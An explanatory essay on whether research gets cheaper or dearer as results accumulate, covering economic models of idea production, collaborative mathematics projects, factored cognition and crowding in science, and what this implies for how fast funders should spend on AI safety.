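# Parallel and serial research: how the cost of research changes as results accumulate, and what this means for spending on AI safety

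## What it means for research to become cheaper or dearer

AI safety research is the study of how to build advanced AI systems that people can control and that do not cause catastrophes. Philanthropic foundations fund a good part of it, and each has to decide whether to spend its money now or later, as well as which projects to fund. If a foundation waits, its money earns interest, and in ten years the foundation may know better which problems matter. But nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) will arrive, and safety research finished after that may be no help.

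How fast a funder should spend depends partly on how today's research changes the cost of later research. Results can make further research cheaper by opening up easier problems that many people can work on at once. They can also make it more expensive by using up the easy problems and leaving a few hard ones. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled both cases for a single funder trying to raise the chance that AGI goes well. In their model, the funder should spend faster if costs fall or rise than if they stay constant. They found the result for rising costs more surprising and left it for later work.

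### An equation for the cost of research

Leave aside for now the tendency of old research to go out of date. The core of Cook and Corlouer's account of how a field grows is then a short equation:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α

R is the research stock, a single number for the amount of useful research the field has accumulated. Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers and safe AI models in it as well as technical knowledge. The left-hand side, dR/dt, is the pace of research, the number of units the field adds to the stock per year. The funder controls x, the amount it spends in a year.

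The exponent η (eta) gives the returns to spending, or how much faster research goes when the funder spends more at any one time. If η = 1, doubling spending doubles the pace of research. If η is below 1, returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer used η = 0.3, so doubling the budget speeds research up by a factor of only 1.23.

The exponent α (alpha) measures the returns to the stock, or how existing research changes the yield of new spending. If α is positive, each new unit of research gets cheaper as the stock grows, and the field does falling-cost research. If α is negative, each new unit gets more expensive, and the field does rising-cost research. If α is zero, the size of the stock doesn't affect the cost.

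Nobody has measured these numbers for AI safety with any confidence. Cook chose the model's inputs himself and noted that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90% range for η was 0.1 to 0.6. He guessed zero for α, with a range from −1.5 to 1, so he did not claim to know whether research becomes cheaper or dearer as results accumulate.

To see the effect of the exponents, suppose a field has a stock of 100 units, and a funder who spends $100 million a year gets ten new units, at an average of $10 million each. Suppose also that η stays at 0.3 while the stock doubles to 200 units.

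| After the stock doubles | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, if spending stays at $100 million | 14.1 units a year (1.41 times) | 10 units a year | 7.1 units a year (0.71 times) |
| Average cost of a unit at that spending | $7.1 million | $10 million | $14.1 million |
| Yearly spending that keeps the old pace | about $31 million (0.31 times) | $100 million | about $317 million (3.2 times) |

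The top row is 2 raised to the power α. The bottom row is the budget multiple that exactly offsets this change in pace. Because pace scales with the budget raised to the power η, here 0.3, that multiple is 2 raised to the power −α/0.3. Dividing by 0.3 makes the bottom row change much more than the top one. When η is low, extra money buys little extra speed, so a funder has to more than triple its spending to make up for a 29% loss of pace. A funder whose field has sped up by 41% can likewise cut its budget by more than two thirds and still go as fast as before. With η at 1, the bottom row would read 0.71 and 1.41. A claim that research has become "half as expensive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the funder is holding its budget or its pace fixed.

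The effect also grows over time. If the funder in the example keeps spending $100 million a year and costs stay constant, the stock takes ten years to go from 100 to 200 units and twenty more to reach 400. With α at 0.5, the two doublings take 8.3 and 11.7 years. With α at −0.5, they take 12.2 and 34.5 years. The three fields are hard to tell apart during the first doubling, and an observer with ten years of noisy data might well guess the wrong sign for α. The second doubling takes almost three times as long in the rising-cost field as in the falling-cost one.

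The sign of α depends on how one measures the stock of research. If each new theorem costs the same as the last, counting theorems gives α = 0. But if theorems are useful mostly in combination, so that their total usefulness grows with the square of their number, the same field has α = 0.5 when measured by usefulness. If usefulness grew more slowly than the count, because later theorems mattered less, α would be negative. Cook and Corlouer count effort, adjusted for its quality and relevance, in units they describe as "semi-arbitrary". It makes sense for a funder to measure research by its effect on the chance that AGI goes well, and α measured that way could have the opposite sign from α measured by counting papers.

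A constant α is a simplification too. A field might have rising costs while it is stuck on a few basic questions and falling costs once someone answers them. Cook and Corlouer point out that a more careful model would let α change as the stock grows.

### What "parallel" and "serial" refer to

People often call research "parallel" or "serial", but these words cause confusion because people use them for three separate properties: the effect of past results on the cost of new ones (α), the effect of doing more research at once (η), and serial depth. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, however much anyone spends.

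Suppose a trench must be 100 metres long and one digger can clear a metre a day. A hundred diggers spaced along the line can finish in a day, so the returns to working in parallel are excellent and the serial depth is close to zero. If some of the ground is soft and some is rocky, and the diggers start with the soft stretches, each further metre takes more labour and so costs more than the last. The trench is then a rising-cost project, even though everyone can still work on it side by side.

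A twenty-floor tower takes at least twenty weeks to build, however many workers are hired, if the concrete of each floor needs a week to harden before it can carry the next. If the site gets crowded, a hundred workers may also achieve little more than fifty. But the crew gets quicker with practice and reuses its moulds, so the fifteenth floor costs less than the second. The tower has falling costs, poor returns to doing more at once, and great serial depth.

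Cook and Corlouer use "parallel" and "serial" to describe the sign of α. Their "highly parallelizable" case has α = 0.5 and their "highly serial" case has α = −0.5. By this definition the trench is serial and the tower is parallel, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would say.

There is some logic to this usage. Suppose results open up new lines of work, and the funder splits a fixed budget evenly among all the lines. If the number of lines doubles, each gets half the money and, at η = 0.3, runs at 0.81 times its former speed. With twice as many lines, the field as a whole moves 1.62 times as fast. If that happens every time the stock doubles, α is 0.7. More room for parallel work can therefore make α positive. But other changes, such as better tools, can do so too, and a field can have plenty of room for parallel work from the start without getting cheaper as results accumulate.

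Even Cook and Corlouer's paper uses "serial" in two senses. Their model has an optional "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. They describe research in that period as probably "highly serial", because only a few skilled people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, would have the information and tools to contribute. By their own convention, serial research has a negative α, but here they set α at 0.3 because those few people could build on existing results. They set η at 0.05, so doubling the budget would speed the work up by less than 4%. These values make sense together, but "serial" here refers to the low η.

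Other writers mean serial depth, or something near it. Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) needs "serial time", meaning calendar years that extra researchers cannot replace. Extra researchers also cannot shorten some delays in medicine, such as required notice periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that US regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

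The equation does not include such a minimum. Suppose a research programme would take thirty years at $100 million a year. If η is 0.3, a funder who wants it done in three years has to multiply the yearly budget by about 2,150, to roughly $215 billion. That sum is absurd, but under the equation some budget is large enough to meet any deadline, even a single afternoon. A lower η only makes the required budget larger.

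In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the standard economic models of growth on this point. His example is a robot factory that wants to make its robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find possible improvements, implement and test them, and probably repeat this several times. Within AI research, he distinguishes two obstacles. Experiments have serial depth, since some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also have to coordinate, which means avoiding duplicate work, learning from one another and fitting their results together. A low η would capture coordination problems reasonably well, at least for moderate changes in spending, but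 it would not capture serial depth.

Serial depth can shrink, though. Trammell notes that an accurate simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and that faster chips would shorten each run of an experiment. Money cannot remove the wait with today's tools. A funder can pay for better tools, but developing them also takes time.

### The economists' version

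Economists have used almost the same equation for decades to explain how research drives economic growth. They call it a knowledge production function, and it relates new knowledge to the researchers at work and the knowledge that already exists. The modern form comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Jones modified an earlier model by Paul Romer after finding that models of that family did not fit the historical record of industrialised countries. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) writes the equation as dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ.

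The symbols are easy to confuse. Jones's A is the stock of ideas, and his R is the number of researchers. Cook and Corlouer's full equation also has a λ (lambda), but it stands for the rate at which existing research gains or loses value by itself. From here on, λ has the economists' meaning, and δ (delta) stands for depreciation, the yearly rate at which past research loses its usefulness.

| Quantity | Cook and Corlouer | Jones |
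|---|---|---|
| Accumulated research | R | A |
| Current effort | x, in money | R, in researchers |
| Effect of more effort at the same time | η | λ |
| Effect of the existing stock | α | φ |

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the two effects "stepping on toes" and "standing on shoulders". Stepping on toes is the loss from duplication and crowding when more researchers work at once, and it pushes λ below one. It can happen by accident, as when two people independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or on purpose, as when firms race for a patent. Standing on shoulders is the help that earlier discoveries give to later ones, and it pushes φ up. Good opportunities may also be running out, which would push φ down. The net result is φ, which is negative when depletion outweighs the help.

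φ and α match closely, provided both use the same measure of the stock. λ and η match less closely, because λ usually applies to the number of researchers and η to the amount of money. If λ is 0.75 and a doubled budget pays for only 1.5 times as many researchers, because competition among funders raises salaries, then research speeds up by a factor of 1.36 and η is about 0.44. Where talent is scarce, η can fall well below λ, and a funder that uses an economist's λ in place of η will expect too much from its money. Jones and Williams avoid this gap by measuring research effort as the amount of economic output devoted to it, including laboratory equipment.

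The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", which is common in this literature, is a bigger source of confusion. Jones uses it to mean that raising the stock by a given percentage takes more and more effort, which is true whenever φ is below one. The next unit gets more expensive only if φ is below zero, a much stronger condition. When φ is between zero and one, ideas are getting harder to find in Jones's sense, but the research still counts as falling-cost. The example with α = 0.5 is in this range. The field added 10 units a year when it had 100, or 10%, and 14.1 a year when it had 200, or 7.1%, so each unit had become cheaper even though each percentage point had become more expensive.

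Whether the cost per unit of research or the cost per percentage increase matters depends on what the research is for. Growth economists care about percentages because living standards compound. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of a good outcome depends on how much research exists when AGI arrives, regardless of its growth rate, so the relevant cost is the cost per unit. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, in the economists' sense, is therefore not by itself evidence that α is negative.

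## The case that research becomes cheaper as results accumulate

Suppose a foundation pays for two-year research posts in a field so young that nobody has stated its problem clearly. A newcomer needs eighteen months to learn what others have thought and tried, which leaves six months of useful work. Then someone isolates a part of the problem that a newcomer can understand in three months. Each post now yields twenty-one useful months for the same money, so each useful month costs less than a third as much as before. Cook and Corlouer have this sort of change in mind when they allow α to be positive.

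Tools are another reason to expect research costs to fall. The first team to run a new kind of experiment has to write its own software and invent its own test of success, and later teams can reuse both. AI safety lacked such tools for a long time. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, said that researchers in the area disagreed more than those in an ordinary academic field and had no mature method that everyone expected to make progress. A field can only solve these problems by doing research.

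Results can also attract researchers. Christiano observed that machine-learning researchers are interested in problems that are obvious or that affect today's systems, and he expected more of them to join if the risks proved real. A field with clear problems can therefore hire from a bigger pool. But if it has to match what AI companies pay, some of the gain goes to higher salaries, and the cost of a unit of research falls by less than the quality of the staff rises.

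### Combining old ideas

Economists have a more general argument, based on counting combinations of ideas. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing the varieties it already has. He wanted to explain the knowledge production function instead of just assuming it, so he modeled new ideas as new combinations of old ones. A station with 100 varieties can make 4,950 different crosses and one with 200 can make 19,900, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of crosses to try.

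Although this looks like strong support for a positive α, someone has to try the crosses. Weitzman concluded that possible ideas are abundant, and that the work of turning them into something usable is what ultimately limits growth. A model of the breeding station, much simpler than his, shows how this affects costs. Suppose one cross in a hundred gives a useful new variety, and in each round the station tries every cross it hasn't tried before.

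| Round | Varieties at the start | Untried crosses | New varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,420 |

The station's output grows rapidly, but so does the number of crosses it has to make. It still needs about a hundred crosses for each success, so a new variety gets cheaper only if crosses do. And if the station can try only 5,000 crosses a year, it gets about 50 new varieties a year whether it owns 624 or 6,000. Once testing is the bottleneck, α is zero, however many combinations remain untried.

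The cost can still fall if breeders can tell in advance which crosses look promising, because a larger stock gives them more to choose from. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) combines Weitzman's idea with the statistics of extreme values. Suppose the values of the possible combinations follow an exponential distribution, in which each further unit of value makes a combination rarer by the same factor. The best of N combinations is then worth roughly the natural logarithm of N. Quadrupling the number of crosses from 4,950 to 19,900 raises the value of the best from about 8.5 to about 9.9, an improvement of only 16%. If a combination can use any number of ingredients, the gains don't shrink as ingredients accumulate. Each new ingredient doubles N and so adds about 0.69 to the value of the best combination, provided somebody can find it without trying them all.

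The effort needed for testing can also fall, as it did in mathematics between 2009 and 2025. That changed how finely a group of mathematicians could divide a problem.

### Two experiments in dividing up mathematics

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested on his blog that a large group might solve a research problem together online, and he soon launched the first Polymath project. Anyone could post a comment, however small the idea. According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on the eighth project, the first project drew many comments within a day. Later projects had mixed results. Several began with as much energy as the first but stalled because nobody could get past the obstacles that the early ideas ran into, and too few people kept paying attention.

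The eighth project built on a theorem by Yitang Zhang, who had proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Participants set out to understand his proof and shrink the number, and they got it down to 246. Because they had a single number to reduce, it was easy to see whether a proposal would be an improvement if it was correct, though someone still had to read the argument to check that it was.

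*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) points out that Polymath needed human moderators to review the contributions and fit them together. This work limits how far the method can grow. The paper describes a project organised by Terence Tao that began in September 2024 and had to settle more than twenty-two million statements.

The statements concern magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set, as addition does for whole numbers. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of members. Under the commutative law, for instance, the order of the two members makes no difference. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, it asked whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

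One of them is whether the commutative law implies the associative law, under which it makes no difference where the brackets go. It doesn't, and averaging two numbers is a counterexample. The average of 0 and 4 is 2 in either order. But averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, while averaging 0 with 0 first and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2.

More than fifty people, most of whom did not know one another well, worked on the questions. They used automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. They finished on 14 April 2025, after about seven months, and found that 37% of the implications were true.

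Many of the answers followed from others with almost no extra work. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. Every result also has a mirror image with the operation in the opposite order. Contributors needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications, so each proof settled about 770 on average. A single magma could also refute many false implications at once. Contributors often made progress by noticing a pattern that let the provers settle a whole batch of implications.

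The work could be split this finely because contributors had to submit their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At five minutes each, human referees would have needed about twenty-five working years to check the roughly 600,000 results, true and false, that contributors proved directly. With Lean, nobody had to trust or even follow a stranger's algebra. The organisers also ran a second program to confirm that no proof relied on assumptions outside a small approved set, as a precaution against proofs, perhaps from AI tools, that exploited a loophole. They set up an automatic system that let people claim tasks and kept two people from holding the same one, which reduced duplicated work.

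We cannot infer a value of α directly from this success. Bolan and colleagues chose the question because it would split well, and millions of its parts were open to parallel work from the first day. That is a reason to expect good returns to spending, η, whatever the sign of α. Costs also did not keep falling to the end. Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed a separate, delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. When contributors asked the same questions about finite magmas only, they could not settle one implication and its mirror image.

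Better evidence of falling costs is that the project reused earlier work and produced work that others have reused. Contributors drew on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, and some of their own lemmas were suitable for adding to it. In an earlier Lean project, Tao had tracked tasks by hand in chat threads. The organisers automated much of that work this time, and the effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted their method. Other researchers have used the results as test material. *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on equational proofs that a computer can certify, cites both a study of how the theorem prover Vampire performed on the project's questions and a solver for implications between equations.

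A shared stock of this kind needs upkeep. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of more than 110 projects in formalised mathematics. The projects were written for versions of Lean as far apart as 4.6 and 4.33, and a proof written for one version may not run in another until someone repairs it. This depreciation offsets part of the savings from shared tools.

### Answering questions in small pieces

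Outside mathematics, people rarely agree so completely on what counts as a correct step, but some AI safety researchers have asked whether ordinary reasoning can be divided up in a similar way. They proposed factored cognition, the idea that many workers could answer a hard question together, each solving a small part while knowing little about the rest. One worker splits the question into easier ones and passes them to other workers, who may split them again. Workers then pass their answers back up for others to combine. Safety researchers cared about this because a developer might use many copies of an AI system in the same way to supervise a system more capable than any single copy. Christiano worked on a version called amplification.

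Suppose workers split a question into five, then split each resulting question into five, for four rounds in total. That makes 156 splitting tasks, 625 small questions to answer and 156 combining tasks, or 937 tasks. If each takes an hour, one person needs 937 hours. A large enough crowd needs only nine hours, because the job has a serial depth of nine tasks.

But if workers get each task right 99% of the time, independently of one another, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the crowd succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts. With a checker that catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes and sends those tasks back, the crowd succeeds about 99% of the time. The Equational Theories Project used Lean as such a checker. A crowd discussing whether a safety plan is sound, for example, has to rely on other people's judgement, which is slower and less reliable.

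Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments on factored cognition with human participants. By the time of Christiano's interview in 2019, it was scaling them up, and OpenAI had just hired two people for similar work. Christiano still considered it an open question whether people can reliably break questions into even slightly easier ones, and he wanted more trials to find the hard cases. Experiments with AI agents as safety researchers now bear on the same question.

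### Whether safety differs from the rest of AI research

Even if safety research is easy to split among people working in parallel, other AI research might be easier to split. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, raised this worry about "friendly AI", an older name for AI whose goals suit humanity. He thought friendly AI depended on insights that take serial time, whereas people might cobble together an unfriendly AI in many different ways. Faster economic growth could then speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

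Christiano disagreed in the discussion below the post. He said the argument needed several claims to all be true, including that serial depth was the main extra difficulty of friendly AI, and he did not see how anyone could defend giving any of them more than even odds. He also questioned the link with growth. If a million extra knowledge workers arrived for one year and then left, it wasn't obvious to him that this would make the relevant AI work more parallel, unless much of that work happened in that year.

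In the 2019 interview, Wiblin asked Christiano about speeding up all AI research, including safety, by 20%. Christiano thought it would make little difference to the long term, because it would mostly bring the same events forward. This is weak evidence that safety research is as parallel as the rest, because the question assumed that safety could speed up by the same 20%, which people who think safety needs serial time deny. Christiano gave stronger evidence when he said he would welcome a world with twice as many people in AI if half of them cared about the long term, even though it would leave less time to think about alignment. But his reason was that such a field would handle problems more responsibly, and he did not claim that it would solve them faster.

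His description of the work gives better reasons for doubting that safety is a special case. He thought that getting AI systems to do what people want was closely tied to making them more capable. Much of the work he wanted done, such as testing systems on deliberately difficult cases and building up engineering teams, resembles other machine-learning research and should be about as easy to divide among teams. He also thought that researchers might succeed without a complete theory, by trying many things on real systems and seeing what worked. But he found it hard to say how money would help with the conceptual work of finding an approach that would still work for very powerful systems, though he was keen for people with a talent for it to try.

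### Before a problem is well posed

Sceptics can accept these successes but object that the projects began late. Zhang had already made his breakthrough on prime gaps when the eighth Polymath project started. The Equational Theories Project grew out of a precise question posted on MathOverflow in July 2023, about which laws lie between two others, and its contributors inherited a proof checker and a library from earlier researchers. When Polymath participants met an obstacle that nobody knew how to get round, having a large and keen group was not enough. If AI safety is still waiting for its equivalent of Zhang's theorem, these cases show only what may happen after that breakthrough, and funders still have to pay for the years of work leading up to it.

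The reply is that early results make a problem well posed. Zhang's theorem gave later mathematicians a number to reduce. Christiano's work on alignment is a more modest example. Some years before the interview, he thought an AI system would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He later came to think that it might be good enough for a system to respect people's short-term preferences, so long as they stay informed and in control and can correct its course. He said he had changed his mind because he had reasoned wrongly about many things at first. If his later view is right, those years of partly mistaken work replaced a very large problem with a smaller one, and later researchers can start from the smaller one.

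This reply only supports the claim that research becomes cheaper after a certain point. It gives no reason to think that the early results get cheaper, so an early funder may pay a high price per unit of research, partly to lower the price later.

How far the price then falls depends on whether safety researchers can check one another's work cheaply. Christiano was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, in which one party searches for situations where a system would fail catastrophically, but he warned that the searcher will not think of everything. A thousand teams' systems could all pass the same test and share a flaw it missed. Verification aims to prove that a system behaves acceptably across a whole range of inputs. Christiano saw it as partly a response to this weakness, and he wanted researchers to study its limits too.

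## The case that research becomes dearer as results accumulate

A clearly stated problem can shorten a newcomer's training, but a growing literature can lengthen it again. In the earlier example of a foundation that pays for two-year research posts, each post yields 21 useful months when a newcomer needs only three months of reading. If another decade of results raises the reading to a year, each post yields only 12 useful months, and a useful month costs 75% more. Cook and Corlouer give this kind of catching up as one reason α might be negative.

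### Learning what others already know

The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the burden of knowledge. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the economists' equation for new ideas.) Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, pointed out that one must first climb up their backs, by learning what they knew, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

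He looked for signs of this in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The records don't give inventors' ages, so he searched a public website by name and postcode and found birth dates for about 55,000 of them. This was not a random sample, because the records give postcodes only for inventors who had at some time patented without first signing the rights over to an employer.

Benjamin Jones found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the period he studied, and that teams grew in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade. People who invented alone also became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next, by roughly 6% per decade, which Jones takes as a sign of specialisation. Longer training should give people broader knowledge, so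 if inventors train for longer and still specialise more, the most likely explanation is that they have more to learn.

He was surprised to find that inventors in fields that build on more earlier work didn't start later, although their teams were bigger (2.91 inventors per patent for drugs, against 1.41 for amusement devices). In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was 29. He argues that people choose their field partly by what it pays and how much they must learn. Fewer people enter the demanding fields, until the rewards even out and a similar amount of training is worthwhile in every field. Inventors in a demanding field then learn a smaller share of its knowledge and rely on colleagues for the rest.

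This mechanism affects α rather than crowding, because even a foundation that hires only one researcher pays for the longer training. Benjamin Jones's model handles crowding with a separate parameter. But α turns negative only if the burden outweighs the help that old results give. Suppose that doubling the stock of results would speed up research by 23% if researchers' expertise stayed equally broad, which is an α of 0.3. If the doubling also narrows their expertise enough to make each researcher 10% less productive, the field still speeds up by 11%. If the loss is 30%, the field slows by 14% and α is about −0.2. The patent data show that the burden grew, but not whether α is negative. Bigger teams don't settle this either, since a bigger team might finish sooner.

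Shorter productive careers also make research more expensive. Jones (2010) found in *Age and Great Invention* that innovators are productive over a narrowing span of their lives, and the loss is greatest if people are most able when young. AI safety is much younger than most of the technologies in the patent records, so learning the existing work may not yet be its main expense, but it could become so if the field keeps growing.

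### Picking the easy results first

Researchers usually solve the problems they find easy before the ones they find hard. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats research as picking apples from a tree. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their model concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, but it is easier to explain with only people at first.

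Each dollar finds the same fraction of the remaining apples. If $1 million buys about ten apples when the tree holds 100, it buys about five when 50 are left and one when ten are left. Doubling the budget at any moment doubles the rate of picking, so η is 1 and the whole rise in cost comes from α. When people have picked a third of the apples, α is −0.5, the value Cook and Corlouer used for their serial case. It is −1 when half are left and −9 when a tenth are left.

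Now add agents that are cheap but can't reach the top of the tree:

apples remaining = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach. The funder spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high ones, which only people can reach. Spending on agents therefore affects only the first term.

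Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 60 of them on low branches, and that agents search the low branches five times as fast per dollar as people do.

| | Low apples left | High apples left | Cost of the next apple, using agents | Cost of the next apple, using people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | $33,000 | $100,000 |
| After $1 million on agents | 36 | 40 | $55,000 | $131,000 |
| After $3.6 million on agents | 10 | 40 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
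| After a further $6.9 million on people | 5 | 20 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The funder should begin with agents, because their results initially cost a third as much as people's. But agents can find only the easier results, and these run out. The cost per result rises more slowly for people, who can also find the harder ones. After the funder has spent $3.6 million on agents, the next result costs the same from either, and the rest of the money should go to people. By then the agents have found 50 results, which would have cost $6.9 million with people. Another $3.6 million on agents would find only about eight more. Spreading that second $3.6 million over ten years would make no difference, because waiting doesn't create more results that agents can find.

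Cunningham and Shetty conclude that two agents are not as good as two people, even though one agent may be as good as one person. They estimate very loosely that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied optimisation problem about as much as a professional would in a week. Elsewhere in the same note, they put it at a month.

The evidence comes mostly from AI engineering. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Muon, a new training method that people invented, cut the time by 21% in one step, while two of the contributions made with AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try some 700 changes to a similar program over two days. It found about 20 that helped, mostly by adjusting settings, for a total gain of about 11%. These examples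 are from early 2026 or before, and a stronger agent can find improvements that these systems could not. This model of research then predicts another burst of cheap results, followed by the same slowdown at a higher level of performance.

The model's makers acknowledge that it is weak as a general account of research because it assumes that human discoveries never open up new work for agents. Weitzman assumes nearly the opposite in his breeding station model, where every new variety creates more crosses to try. If each human discovery opened up two new tasks for agents, it could lower the cost of the next discovery.

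The rise in cost also depends on counting every apple equally. In the model, people spend the same amount on the first half of the apples, the next quarter, and the eighth after that. If each of these batches were worth the same, the cost per unit of value would be constant and α would be zero. Cunningham and Shetty use a conversion of this sort to fit their apples to the economists' equation. That conversion might suit AI safety, where one unsolved problem could cause a catastrophe and the last few solutions could be worth more than the first few. But if the last problems are both hard and minor, the funder pays more for solutions that are worth less.

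### Problems that few people can solve

Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and worked on it with Stan Mazor. According to a history that Benjamin Jones quotes, neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and probably only one person in the world did, the engineer Federico Faggin. Ten times the budget could have paid for many more engineers at that moment, but probably not for another who could do this. Cook and Corlouer similarly describe their serial case as a field whose progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve.

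Scarcity by itself lowers η but does not change α. Suppose a field has always depended on the same five people, who already work on it full time. Doubling the budget mostly raises their pay, so η is close to zero. But if their hundredth result takes them no longer than their tenth did, the field has constant costs.

α can be negative only if researchers able to do the remaining work become scarcer as results accumulate. Suppose 100 researchers could work on a field's early questions, but only 50 can work on those that remain once the stock of results has doubled. If those 50 work no faster than before, the pace halves on the same budget and α is −1. Specialisation makes this scarcity more likely, because each expert covers less ground and fewer can take any particular step.

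Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models the shortage mathematically. A laboratory has a leader with a fixed amount of judgement, C, and buys an amount of execution, X, such as running experiments and writing code. Its output is C^(1−β) · X^β. At his benchmark of β = 0.6, ten times as much execution gives only about four times the output, because the same leader has to direct all of it. This is a case of low η. Fourie assumed the form of the equation and a range for β, so the numbers illustrate the bottleneck rather than measure it.

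When a field narrows to a few hard problems, each result may cost more than the last, and extra money may also become less useful. Cook and Corlouer assume that diminishing returns stay fixed over time, and they list this among their model's limitations. In the earlier example, with α at −0.5, the funder had to more than triple its budget. If η had meanwhile fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, the funder would have had to multiply its budget by 32.

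### Crowded attention

More researchers also write more papers, and nobody can read them all. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know and judge new ideas by their relation to it. If too many new ideas appear at once, none may hold attention long enough to spread through the field.

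They analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations among them, in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. When electrical and electronic engineering had about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

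The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order doesn't change. It was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, on average, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

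Chu and Evans also scored papers for disruption. The score is positive when later papers tend to cite a work without citing the sources it built on. The first three columns below give their estimates, and the last is the first multiplied by the third.

| Papers a year in the field | Share with a positive disruption score | Share that rank among the top 5% for disruption | Such highly disruptive papers a year |
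|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The largest fields produce more highly disruptive papers than small ones, but a field with a hundred times as many papers has only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of highly disruptive papers measures progress, this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4 on the total number of papers. That is in the range Cook guessed for η, but the figure is based on papers rather than money, and it is unreliable because it compares different fields at different times.

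Field size here means papers per year, so the finding is mainly evidence about η. A funder who pays for the same hundred papers over ten years instead of one should cause less crowding. The finding would be evidence about α if the cause were the age of a field and the weight of its established work. Chu and Evans consider this possibility in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, suggesting that a young field might explore in many directions until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, which then helps it to grow. They found that size had an effect beyond that of the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

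Citations are also a poor guide to progress. The same 1976 article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. They add that progress may now happen in specialities smaller than the subjects they studied. Physics Today raised a related doubt, whether averaging over a field as broad as applied physics could produce spurious correlations. Chu and Evans's best reply is that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that similar gains now take much more research effort, but this does not show that crowding is the reason.

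The problem can affect AI safety even though it is a small speciality. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and safety researchers who want machine-learning engineers to use their work have to compete for those engineers' attention.

### Cheaper ways to reach the frontier

Researchers don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. They can work in teams, learn from a textbook instead of the original papers, and use instruments without knowing how to build them. A theory that replaces a hundred special cases with one rule also leaves them less to learn. Benjamin Jones accepts this, and thinks that a scientific revolution could simplify what people need to know and that better education could get them to the frontier sooner.

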